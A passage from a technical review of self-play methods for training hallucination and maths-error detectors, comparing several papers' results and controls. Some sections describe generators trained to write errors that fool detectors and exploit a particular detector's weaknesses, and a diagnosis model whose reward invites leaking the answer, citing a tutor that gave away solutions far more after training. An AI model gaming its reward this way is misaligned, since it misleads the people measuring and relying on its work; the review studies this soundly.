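The plain detector, which lists suspect words without explaining why, started out much stronger. After fine-tuning on RAGTruth's human labels, and before any self-play, the Qwen version scored 78.9, which is 4.6 points higher than the reasoning detector scored after all of its three rounds.

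| Base model and training | Question answering | Summarisation | Data-to-text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human labels | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, plus one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama, human labels | 74.2 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama, plus one round of self-play | 74.8 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 78.4 |

Here the data-to-text score hardly changed, because training on the human labels had already raised it above 91. The reasoning detector's large gain on data-to-text therefore recovered only part of what plain imitation of the labels achieves, and its final score was still ten points lower.

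In the other two tasks, question answering and summarisation, the Qwen detector together caught 12 more errors and raised 2 fewer false alarms. These gains are small, but in one way they are more encouraging than the reasoning detector's, because flagging more readily could not also have reduced false alarms. Across all three tasks, the Qwen detector found 20 more of the 943 errors and raised 7 more false alarms. The Llama detector also found 20 more errors, but it raised 15 more false alarms and its average precision fell by a point. The same procedure helped two model families, which is some reassurance that the effect is not an accident of one run.

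The plain Qwen detector also beat RAG-HAT, an earlier specialised detector that learned partly from explanations written by GPT-4-turbo and scores 78.0. Fine-tuning alone was enough to beat it, and self-play added the last 1.6 points. For someone who has RAGTruth's labels and wants the best detector of this size, the results favour the plain version with one round of self-play. Written reasoning might still be worth using where people need to see why the detector flagged an answer.

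### LLM-AggreFact and the comparison with FaithLens

On LLM-AggreFact, Yang and colleagues report successive scores of 82.5, 83.8 and 84.4. The gains are again small, falling from 1.3 points to 0.6, which is roughly six verdicts on 983 items.

Yang and colleagues' self-play detector averages 84.4 on the eleven datasets it shares with the *FaithLens* evaluation. That is 2.4 points below FaithLens, a detector with eight billion parameters, which averages 86.8 on the same datasets, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averages 86.4. The published averages for FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are slightly lower, at 86.4 and 86.1, because they include a twelfth dataset, HoVer, on which Yang and colleagues did not test their detector. HoVer's claims need evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles.

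FaithLens has no adversarial generator. Its training starts from existing collections of documents, claims and labels, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, writes an argument, a short explanation and a verdict for each claim. Three filters then discard most of this material:

- An example goes if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the known label.
- An explanation must make the small model more confident of the correct label than it was without it.
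- To keep the examples varied, the researchers sort them into ten clusters and take the central example of each. A candidate stays only if showing it to the small model makes the correct labels more likely on at least half of these ten.

Of 35,554 examples, 11,929 remain after filtering. The small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learns to imitate these, then trains with reinforcement learning on 16,714 more. It receives one reward for a correct verdict, another for using the required format, and a third if its explanation enables a copy of Llama without this training to reach the correct verdict.

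The small model is thus learning to reason from a larger one, a practice called distillation, which Yang and colleagues set out to avoid. But distillation does not explain the whole result, because FaithLens scores higher than its teacher, DeepSeek, which averages 84.8 on the eleven shared datasets. Across all twelve datasets, FaithLens's score drops by 3.0 points without the imitation of DeepSeek's reasoning, 5.2 without the filters, and 3.8 without reinforcement learning. The choice of training examples therefore appears to matter at least as much as imitating DeepSeek.

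The base model also affects the score. FaithLens averaged 84.9 over twelve datasets when built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instead of 86.4, so its results don't prove that distillation beats self-play by 2.4 points. They do show that a fixed set of well-chosen examples can produce a stronger detector than this self-play loop has so far, provided a larger model is available to help. Some of those examples are themselves adversarial, since they come from Adversarial NLI, where people earned bonuses for writing examples that misled a model.

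### The control with a static generator

The main argument for self-play is that a detector needs a generator that changes along with it. Yang and colleagues tested this by rerunning the loop without updating the generator. The detector's score on LLM-AggreFact fell from 83.3 after round one to 73.6 after round two, whereas it reached 84.4 when the generator was updated.

After one round, the detector trained with the static generator was only 1.1 points short of the best score in the experiment. It then lost 9.7 points in round two and ended well below 82.5, the lowest score reported for the evolving loop. The final gap of 10.8 points amounts to about 106 verdicts, far more than chance in the choice of test items would explain. In this set-up, further training on the static generator's output made the detector much worse, and updating the generator avoided this.

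The detector's score collapsed. If the old errors had only become too easy, as the usual argument holds, the score should have leveled off. Something in the second batch seems to have trained the detector in the wrong direction.

Wrong labels are one possible explanation, since the screening before each detector stage concentrates them as the detector improves. By round two the detector would catch most of a static generator's real errors, so the remaining batch could be mostly labelling mistakes, even though the generator was no worse than before. If so, better validity checks might have made the static generator work, and the control would be more a test of the checks than of the benefit of harder errors. Reading a few dozen of the retained answers from each version would help settle this.

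Several other comparisons would be needed before the result could count in favour of evolving generators in general.

The control freezes a small model, so it does not test a stronger static generator. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to write its training documents, and a capable model that never changes might supply enough difficult errors for several rounds. *FaithLens* provides indirect evidence for this. Its reinforcement learning used a fixed set of examples and still raised the average over twelve datasets from 82.6 to 86.4, though in a single stage rather than over repeated rounds.

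Even a weak generator occasionally writes a hard error, so an alternative to training the generator is to sample a larger pool of answers and filter it for difficulty. One stage of generator training can require 800,000 verdicts, which would be enough to screen 80,000 answers from a static generator. A balanced training set of 10,000 needs about 5,000 errors, so one usable answer in sixteen would be enough. If this worked as well as training the generator, the generator would need only more sampling. The filter would also have to remove wrong labels, since a larger pool contains more of them.

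Reinforcement learning on a small model can fail for reasons unrelated to the data, such as an unlucky random seed. One failed run and one successful run cannot rule that out. Running each version three or four times would show whether the static generator consistently fails in round two or just happened to fail once.

The evolving loop's gains also shrink over successive rounds, and nobody knows whether a fourth or fifth would add anything. Two or three rounds are too few to tell whether an evolving generator lets the detector keep improving or only delays the point at which training stops helping.

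### How much supervision the loop used

Yang and colleagues write that their framework lets a small model match advanced ones "without external supervision". Taken literally, this is not correct.

The loop needs RAGTruth's human labels for the detector's initial training and HotpotQA's human answers to check the training examples. Even the reasoning detector, which writes its own arguments, relies on RAGTruth's labels, because they were used to select the arguments it learned from.

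In an experiment with a four-billion-parameter detector, the initial reasoning examples also came from another model, the larger Qwen2.5-7B, rather than from the detector itself. This outside help was limited, since Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

The narrower claim that no frontier model writes the errors, arguments or verdicts does hold up. Yang and colleagues used the small base model for the checks that need a language model, to avoid bringing in a stronger one. Their loop shows how to get more out of existing human labels. On RAGTruth, human labels had already brought the detectors to 78.9 for Qwen and 77.3 for Llama, and one round of self-play added 1.6 and 1.1 points respectively.

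Someone who wants a detector for hospital records or legal contracts may have plenty of documents but no labelled errors and no questions with known answers. The current loop cannot start without these. A useful experiment would start the detector from a prompt alone, with no RAGTruth labels, and test whether self-play still improves it. It might not, because a poor first detector would give the generator poor feedback.

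### Whether the generator improved

All these scores measure the detector's performance. Yang and colleagues say that the two roles "co-evolve", but they don't report the fooling rate for each round, so they don't directly show whether the generator improved. The closest evidence is the test of the safeguards, which evaluates one version of the generator without comparing it to earlier or later ones.

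The generator's average reward would not settle the question even if it were available for every round, because the reward depends on the detector, which is also changing.

Researchers could measure the generator's progress with fairly little work by having the untrained generator and the versions from rounds one, two and three write errors for the same few hundred questions. People would check which errors are real, and one fixed detector, preferably one that took no part in the training, would then judge the real ones. If it misses more errors from later generators, the generators have become better at deceiving detectors in general. If only the detector trained alongside them misses more, they have probably learned to exploit that detector's particular weaknesses.

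The static-generator control offers a little indirect evidence that the generator's errors became harder to detect, since the detector did far better with updated generators than without them. Updating must have usefully changed the training material, but the new errors could have been more varied, or more often correctly labelled, without being any harder to detect. The paper's ethics statement warns that the generator learns to write hallucinations that are hard to detect and that others could misuse the generator. That is a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not measure how much harder to detect its errors became.

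## Self-Play Critic: errors planted in single steps of mathematics

In mathematics, a wrong step in a solution should lead to a wrong answer, so a training loop can test a supposed error by checking the answer that follows from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a loop around this test in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), more than a year before *Hallucination Self-Play*. They also measured the generator after each round, which Yang and colleagues did not.

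The generator receives a problem, the solution so far and the next correct step, and rewrites that step to make it wrong. The detector, which Chen and colleagues call a critic, reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, then writes a short critique ending in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In one of their examples, the problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Grouping the digits in pairs from the right gives 1, 01, 10 and 01, so the answer is 1121. The generator wrote 11121 instead, leaving the rest of the step almost unchanged, and the critic detected the extra digit.

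### Starting the two roles

Both roles start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the base models in *Hallucination Self-Play*. Their first training data comes from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 steps from model-written solutions. People marked each step as right or wrong, and the dataset often has both a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial solution.

Chen and colleagues gave such pairs to GPT-4 and asked it to explain how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. GPT-4 had to pick one of five error types (faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or an unsuitable approach), describe the change and then write the incorrect step. The prompt included that step, but GPT-4 had to write as if it did not. The generator learned to imitate 13,000 of these examples. Because the incorrect steps in PRM800K are natural errors, this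 generator began by copying real mistakes, whereas the generator in *Hallucination Self-Play* began with only a prompt.

To create training data for the critic, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, write long critiques of PRM800K steps, which GPT-4o then shortened. They kept 21,800 critiques whose verdict matched the human label. Both roles start from human labels and from text that other models wrote. Only the self-play rounds remove the need for people to label steps, though Chen and colleagues describe their method as doing so.

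### Testing an error by its consequences

In the self-play rounds, three open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters act as *solvers*, writing solutions to problems with known answers. Chen and colleagues pick a random step from a solution that reached the right answer, and the generator alters that step. The same solver then finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair of steps counts only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.

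This makes it hard for the generator to earn a reward with a true statement, because a harmless rewording should barely change the solver's success rate. The difficulty depends on the number of continuations, which Chen and colleagues do not give. If the solver succeeds half the time from either version of a step, a harmless rewording would meet both conditions by luck about 2% of the time with four continuations of each version, and about 0.06% of the time with eight. Success rates near half may well be common, since about 90% of the training data comes from problems that the solver answered correctly in only one or two of four attempts.

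Labels based on a solver's continuations have generally been unreliable. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of error. A weak solver may fail to reach the right answer even from a correct step, which makes the step look wrong, while a strong solver may correct an earlier error, which makes the faulty step look right.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage by training detectors on labels from three sources and testing them on ProcessBench, a set of human-checked solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

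| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Average score | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| A large model reading the text | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 |

Continuations gave the best detector on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that labels are less noisy on problems the solver usually gets right. Chen and colleagues' 75% condition keeps only points from which the solver usually succeeds, so their labels are probably much cleaner than the average score of 40.1 suggests. They do not report checking any labels by hand, but they have released the training data, so anyone could count the mistakes in a sample.

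The check also rejects some real errors. An altered step doesn't count if the solver repairs the mistake even once. A wrong step that still leads to the right answer doesn't count either. For example, one solution evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1 from top and bottom. This divides by zero, but the result, 5, matches the expected answer. The answer check in *Hallucination Self-Play* has a similar gap.

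### The price of running a solver

Continuing solutions takes far more computation than the text checks in *Hallucination Self-Play*. Labelling nearly a million steps in *Beyond the First Error* (2025), with eight continuations each, took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 83 seconds per step.

Chen and colleagues need two sets of continuations for each candidate, and only 21.5% of the first generator's candidates caused the solver to fail. With eight continuations per version, one usable error would take about 74 continuations, or 13 minutes of processor time at the same rate. The actual time may be shorter, since the solutions in *Beyond the First Error* are longer because they include the solver's reflections and corrections.

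A later paper, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), uses almost the same game without a solver. The altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original, with similar but not identical wording. Software then tests whether the two steps' formulas are equivalent and looks for illegal operations, such as division by zero. Training took about 72 processor hours in total.

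This check can catch errors that don't affect the final answer, including the division by zero above. But it partly measures whether a step differs from one correct step, so a step that states another true equation could fail the comparison and get the label "incorrect".

Juneja and colleagues show how their generator's errors changed. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, an early version miscounted the odd numbers. A late version worked out both cases correctly but averaged them as if they were equally likely, which gave 1/4 instead of the correct 2/9. Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by the trained detector scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than those guided by the best competing trained detector, although plain averages of their published scores give a gain of about 2.3 points. The detector still missed cases in which a solver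 used a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has trouble writing such errors.

Neither check transfers easily to documents. The solver check needs a task that continues after the error and ends in a known answer, but a sentence in a summary usually has no such continuation. The formula comparison only works on text that contains formulas. For a question with a known answer, one could put the altered sentence into the source and see whether a model still answers correctly, but that would again test only the details the answer depends on.

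### Rewards and updates

The critic receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator receives +1 for a valid error that the critic misses, and −1 if the critic catches the error or the step fails the solver check. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also reward errors that the critic never catches, and they rely on the solver check alone to exclude true statements.

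Training is offline. The two models first play a large batch of games without being updated, then train on the stored results. This suits a game in which every move requires many solver runs. Training compares each reward with the average of the whole batch, whereas GRPO uses the average of a small group.

The generator's batch has 6,000 examples, split equally among valid errors that the critic missed, valid errors that it caught, and steps that failed the solver check. The average reward is therefore −1/3. Ignoring a penalty for drifting from the starting model, each missed error has an advantage of +1.33, and each caught error or failed step has an advantage of −0.67.

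Half the verdicts in the critic's batch are right and half are wrong. For each valid error, the critic writes four critiques, and Chen and colleagues pair a right one with a wrong one on the same step. If all four critiques catch the error, or none do, there is no pair, much as a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal in GRPO. After the first round of training, accuracy on ProcessBench was 76.8% with pairing and 75.0% without it.

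### What the critic gained

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of natural errors that people had marked. Half the steps in each are correct, so guessing would score 50%. ProcessBench supplies 3,400 steps from solutions by twelve models, and the PRM800K test set supplies 2,682. DeltaBench supplies 1,542 from reasoning models' long solutions, whereas the solutions used in training were short.

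| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

These ProcessBench figures are not comparable with the scores in the earlier table, which come from the benchmark's own task of finding the first error in a whole solution. A detector trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 on that task and 69.7 on the single-step version. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark of frontier models' answers to open-ended problems, points out that most ProcessBench problems have a single final answer, so the results also provide little evidence about proofs.

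The total gains of 4.8 to 6.9 points are too large to be sampling error. The second round's gain of 0.9 points on ProcessBench could be sampling error, because scores on that test are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The final critic scores 2.5 points higher on ProcessBench than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose critiques it first learned from.

Most of the critic's improvement on ProcessBench and DeltaBench came in the first round, when it trained on errors from a generator that had not yet had any adversarial training. That round accounted for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench and 3.9 of the 5.6 on DeltaBench. On PRM800K, the second round contributed more, 3.0 of the 4.8 points.

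Chen and colleagues report results separately for correct and wrong steps on two of the tests. A false alarm is a correct step that the critic flags as wrong.

| Critic | PRM800K, errors caught | PRM800K, false alarms | DeltaBench, errors caught | DeltaBench, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 74.2% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
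| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 31.8% |

On PRM800K, the final critic catches slightly more errors than the initial one and raises fewer false alarms. Simply flagging more steps would tend to increase both counts, and flagging fewer would tend to reduce both, so the critic must have become better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones on this test.

On DeltaBench, the critic's accuracy rose after self-play, although it caught fewer errors. It caught about 86 fewer of the 771 wrong steps, but it also wrongly flagged about 172 fewer of the 771 correct steps. The initial critic barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones, since it flagged more than half of the correct steps as well. The final critic distinguishes them better but misses nearly half the errors. Whether that is an improvement in practice depends on how much harm a missed error does. Errors are also much rarer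 in most real solutions than in this test. If one step in twenty were wrong, about 8% of the final critic's flags would be right, compared with 6% of the initial critic's.

The first round also made the critic flag more steps, both wrong and correct, on PRM800K, but fewer on DeltaBench. A single figure for how readily the critic flags steps would hide this difference, so anyone using such a detector on a new kind of text would need to measure its false alarms on that text first.

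Chen and colleagues also used the final critic to guide solvers. The solver writes one step at a time and rewrites any step that the critic flags, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%. Without a matching run using the critic from before self-play, it is unclear how much of the gain came from self-play. The solvers were not trained, unlike in prover-verifier games, where the model that writes the solutions is trained as well.

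### What the generator gained

Chen and colleagues ran each version of the generator against the same solver and the same two critics, so the versions are comparable. The fooling rates include only errors that passed the solver check.

| Generator | Steps that derail the solver | Fooling rate, initial critic | Fooling rate, round-1 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
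| After round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After round 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |
| Round 1, without the solver's reward | 12.1% | 19.6% | 8.7% |

The generator became better at writing valid errors in both rounds. Its fooling rate against the initial critic rose in the first round and slipped in the second, but the share of all its attempts that both made the solver fail and fooled this critic rose from 4.4% to 8.3% and then 10.2%.

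The evidence that the errors became subtler in general is weaker. The generator trained only on games against the initial critic. Over the two rounds, its fooling rate rose by 9.7 points against that critic but by only 2.7 points against the round-1 critic, so much of what it learned may be specific to the initial critic's weaknesses. Both critics come from the same base model and much the same data, so an unrelated detector would be a better test. Chen and colleagues also don't say how many errors each percentage is based on, and a change of two or three points could be noise.

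The last row of the table comes from a generator trained only on valid errors. It learned to prefer the ones the critic missed, but it never saw an invalid step with a negative reward. Its success against the solver fell to 12.1%, well below where it started, and its fooling rate didn't improve. This is probably because the errors a critic misses tend to be mild, and a generator that learns to make milder changes will more often make one that does no harm. To prevent this, the generator needed to see invalid steps marked as failures, rather than have them left out of its training data.

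### Matched and mismatched opponents

After the first round, Chen and colleagues matched the new generator with the new critic, added the first round's data and trained the critic again. Its accuracy on ProcessBench fell. They then matched the new generator with the initial critic instead and trained that critic on the data from both rounds.

| Training data for the critic | Generator's fooling rate in the newest games | ProcessBench accuracy |
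|---|---|---|
| Initial generator against initial critic | 20.6% | 76.8 |
| The same, plus round-1 generator against round-1 critic | 13.2% | 72.0 |
| The same, plus round-1 generator against initial critic | 32.5% | 77.7 |

The fall of 4.8 points undid most of the first round's gain. It was probably not due to chance, because accuracy also fell, from 75.0% to 71.6%, when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment without pairing the critiques. They conclude that the game must be balanced, because a critic learns little when it wins nearly all the time. They also mention overfitting as a possible cause.

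The figures fit this explanation poorly, though balance may well matter. A fooling rate of 20.6% produced the largest gain in the experiment, so it would be surprising if 13.2% were low enough to cause a collapse. If every error were equally hard, the critic would still reach a mix of right and wrong verdicts over four critiques for 43% of errors, compared with 60% in the first round. A weak opponent would also explain a plateau better than a fall, as with the static-generator control in *Hallucination Self-Play*.

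Wrong labels are another possibility, since they make up a larger share of the apparent successes when the critic is stronger. If 2% of the steps that pass the solver check were actually correct and the critic accepted them all, they would make up 6% of the apparent successes when the fooling rate is 32.5%, and 15% when it is 13.2%.

Besides the balance of the game, the two second-round runs differ in which models wrote the critiques used for training. In the successful run, the initial critic trained only on its own critiques. In the failed run, the critiques came from two different critics, so at least some came from a model other than the one being trained. The training method corrects for this by giving more weight to outputs that the current model is more likely to write, but such corrections become less reliable as the models become less alike. Chen and colleagues don't say which critic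 the failed run started from. If it was the round-1 critic, that critic trained on the first round's data twice, which would fit their suggestion of overfitting.

Mixing the data also makes the small gain from 76.8% to 77.7% hard to interpret. The final critic is the initial critic trained once on about 13,200 examples instead of 6,400, not the round-1 critic trained further. More data, more varied errors or a better-matched opponent could each explain the gain. A run with 13,200 examples from the initial generator would show whether updating the generator helped. To test the effect of balance, one could keep the round-1 critic as the opponent and select the errors it misses about a third of the time.

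Other experiments only modestly support keeping opponents balanced. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compares ways of choosing opponents for language models that compete on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 87.8% when the opponents gradually became harder, 87.5% with opponents of similar strength, 86.1% with very unequal ones, and 85.7% for a model trained alone. These differences are small and come from only two rounds of training.

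In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a card player trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against a strong rule-based opponent, compared with 40.6% for one trained against its own earlier versions. The apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues may arise because a card player's current self is always an equal opponent, whereas a generator and a critic have different tasks and can improve at different speeds, so their newest versions may be badly matched.

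## Hide and Seek Game: one model writes flawed solutions and diagnoses them

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a loop for mathematics in which one small model acts as both generator and detector. The generator writes a complete flawed solution, and the detector, which they call the diagnosis role, explains what is wrong with it. Another model then tries to repair the solution using this diagnosis. Repairs succeeded much more often with diagnoses from the trained model, but the tests do not show that the trained model became better at finding errors.

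### How a round works

The shared model is Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. The problems come from GSM8K (school problems), MATH (competition problems) and NuminaMath-TIR. Each round has four steps.

1. A prompt asks the model for a convincing solution with at least one subtle error that leads to a wrong final answer.
2. A second prompt puts the same model in the diagnosis role. It compares the flawed solution with the correct answer and reports whether there is an error and where.
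3. A fixed repair model receives the flawed solution and the diagnosis, but not the original problem, and writes a corrected solution.
4. An automatic check compares the corrected answer with the known one.

The generator writes eight solutions per problem, and GRPO updates the model on their rewards. The diagnosis role then writes eight diagnoses of the solution with the highest reward for its own update.

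A solution counts as flawed if its final answer doesn't match the answer key. This check takes much less compute than the repeated solver runs in Self-Play Critic.

### The layered reward

Every reward has a main part and a secondary part, which one formula combines:

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The diagnosis role's reward depends mainly on whether it judges correctly if the solution has an error, and secondarily on whether the repair succeeds. The generator's reward depends mainly on whether its final answer is wrong, with a secondary part that is higher when the diagnosis role does badly and the repair fails. Format and length also count a little, and the table assumes that both are as requested.

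| Verdict on a flawed solution | Repair | Diagnosis role's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | Succeeds | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Error found | Fails | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Error missed | Fails | 0.03 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the diagnosis role gets 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.60. Because the repair failed too, its shortfall of 0.40 becomes the secondary part of the generator's reward, and the generator gets 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.76. If the repair had succeeded, the diagnosis role would have received 1.00 and the generator 0.61.

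The generator earns at most 0.05 for a solution with the right final answer, but 0.61 even for an error that the other two models find and repair. Being wrong therefore affects its reward more than hiding the mistake does. In Juneja and colleagues' similar game, which uses separate models for the two roles, the generator earns nothing for an error that the detector catches.

The verdict is the main part of the diagnosis role's reward, but it probably teaches the model little. The model is shown the correct answer, so it can usually tell that a solution is wrong by comparing the last lines. It also hardly ever sees a correct solution. It trains on the solution with the highest reward of eight, which is wrong unless all eight are right. Even if the generator got half its solutions right by accident, all eight would be right for only one problem in 256. Yang and colleagues added faithful answers,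 but this procedure adds no correct solutions, so a model that always reported an error would almost always earn the verdict reward. Most of the useful signal must come from the repairs.

Training a detector on repairs can leave its judgement poor. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Critique-RL* with a three-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics. They tried three rewards based on whether another model answered correctly after reading the critique. Two made the critic too cautious, so it seldom spoiled right answers but fixed too few wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They solved this by first training the critic on verdicts alone, then adding the repair reward while keeping the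 verdict reward. This only works if the critic sees both right and wrong answers.

### One set of weights for two opponents

The main practical reason to use one model for both roles is to save memory. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender, and notes that two models would need twice as much memory. It also argues that a model playing against itself can find and correct its own blind spots, whereas it might overfit to the patterns of an outside attacker. MiliLab's *Seirênes* applies the idea to mathematics by training one model both to write misleading hints and to solve problems despite them.

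The drawback is that two opposed rewards change the same weights. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this conflict in a security game by comparing the directions in which the attacker's and defender's rewards pushed the model. The two roles conflicted when they shared all their weights. Giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, removed the systematic conflict. An update to one adapter leaves the other unchanged. Zou and colleagues did not try separate weights, so it is unclear how much sharing them worsened their results.

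Sharing weights also meant that the same version of the model had to write the flawed solutions and diagnose them. The researchers kept the version whose errors were hardest to repair, but an earlier or later one might have written better diagnoses.

### What a poor opponent teaches the generator

Zou and colleagues compared their generator with two others trained from the same model using the same settings. One had no adversary and was rewarded for wrong answers. The other was also rewarded for high scores from a fixed rater, a setup borrowed from prover-verifier games. The rater was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model that scores answer quality. Each generator wrote flawed solutions to the 94 test problems from NuminaMath-TIR, and five models tried to diagnose and repair them.

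| Generator's opponent | Repairs that failed | Solutions with a trivial error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | Nearly half |
| Fixed rater | 39% | At least 95% |
| Diagnosis role and repair model | 56% | 7% |

Zou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trivial error. In a *result shift*, the reasoning is right but the final answer doesn't match it. For example, a solution might correctly calculate the area of a 10 by 5 centimetre rectangle as 50, then give 60 as the answer. In *explicit contamination*, the solution contains an obvious mistake or a hint that something is wrong, such as a statement, after reaching 50, that the result will be changed. Some solutions contained both kinds.

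Without an adversary, 31.9% of the solutions had a result shift. Changing the last number is the easiest way to be wrong, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. With the fixed rater, 94.6% had explicit contamination. The rater tended to score a solution higher if it admitted its mistake or began correctly before going wrong. That is reasonable for a model meant to recognise good answers, but it trained the generator to write obvious errors.

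Neither trick works well against a repair model. After a result shift, the model only has to follow the correct reasoning to the end, and if the solution states its own mistake, the model can use that statement to find what to fix.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent that learns. The fixed rater gives only a quality score, while the diagnosis role has the correct answer and a repair model to test its report. A frozen copy of the diagnosis role would be a better control. *Peer Pressure* (2026), a study of insecure code, reports a similar control in which the attacker is frozen instead. Its detector reached 64.8% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and safe code) against an attacker that kept learning and 60.8% against a frozen one.

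With 94 problems, the 18-point gap between the fixed rater and the full game is uncertain by up to about 14 points either way. The published 6-point margin on the 56% figure is smaller because it measures the spread among the five repairing models, not the uncertainty from having few problems. Choosing the most deceptive version of the model may also have widened the gap, because Zou and colleagues don't say whether they chose the other two generators the same way.

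Even so, this is better evidence of a generator's progress than Self-Play Critic provides, because the five models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are unrelated to the generator and were not used in its training. The evidence lacks an obvious comparison with the untrained Qwen3-4B, which would show how hard its errors were before any reinforcement learning.

A repair can fail even when the diagnosis finds the error, so the 56% figure does not measure how often errors went unnoticed. During training, the repair model does not see the problem, so the generator can earn reward without hiding its error. For instance, it could misquote the rectangle's length as 12 centimetres at the start. The diagnosis role might notice, but the repair would still fail unless the diagnosis supplied the correct length. Counting how often each model reported "no errors" would separate errors that are hard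 to find from those that are only hard to repair.

### The gains in repair

For the main test, the trained model wrote flawed solutions to problems from all three collections. Each of the five models then tried to repair them, once with its own diagnosis and once with the trained model's. The figures are averages over the three collections.

| Repairing model | Success with its own diagnosis | Success with the trained diagnosis | Gain in points |
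|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 66.2% | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 66.0% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8% | 65.8% | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2% | 70.0% | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 67.0% | 31.4 |

Averaged over the five models, success rose on every collection, by 34 points on school problems, 15 on competition problems and 21 on NuminaMath-TIR. The success rate is how often another model reached the right answer after reading the diagnosis, although the abstract describes the gains as higher accuracy in "error diagnosis".

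Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the diagnoses directly on the 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems. It preferred the trained model's diagnosis in 23% of 470 comparisons and the other model's in 5%, and called the remaining 72% ties. The high share of ties is compatible with the gains in repair, because a 20-point gain requires a different outcome in only about a fifth of cases. But GPT-4o may have preferred some diagnoses because they came closer to revealing the answer.

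### Whether the diagnosis passes on the answer

During training, the diagnosis role receives the correct answer, and its reward is higher when the repair model reaches that answer. The simplest way to increase the reward is to include the answer, or most of it, in the diagnosis. The prompt in the *Model Card for Hide and Seek Game (HSG) Framework* forbids revealing the answer directly and calls for a guiding question instead, but the published reward has no explicit penalty for breaking this rule.

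The model card's example asks for the area of a rectangle measuring 10 by 5 centimetres. The flawed solution correctly finds 50, then subtracts 10 and divides by 2 to get 20. The diagnosis opens with encouragement that gives the answer away by confirming that 10 × 5 = 50. It then identifies the two unnecessary steps, repeats that area is length times width, and asks what 10 times 5 is. In the example, the repair model receives only the description of the error and the guiding question. Neither states the answer, but together they leave the model only one multiplication to do. A diagnosis like this could help a great deal even if the model that wrote it would never have found the error without the answer key.

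Other experiments show how strong the incentive can be. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a model as a mathematics tutor and rewarded it when a simulated student then solved the problem. The untrained tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. After training on student success alone, it did so in 89.5%. A moderate penalty for poor teaching, including giving away solutions, cut this to 25.1%. The student's success rate still rose by 30.9 points during the conversation, compared with 36.2 without the penalty.

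*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a penalty that could suit the diagnosis role. Its helper model rewrites questions to make them easier for another model to solve. A judge model measures how much more predictable the correct answer becomes after the rewrite, and the helper loses reward if the increase exceeds a set limit.

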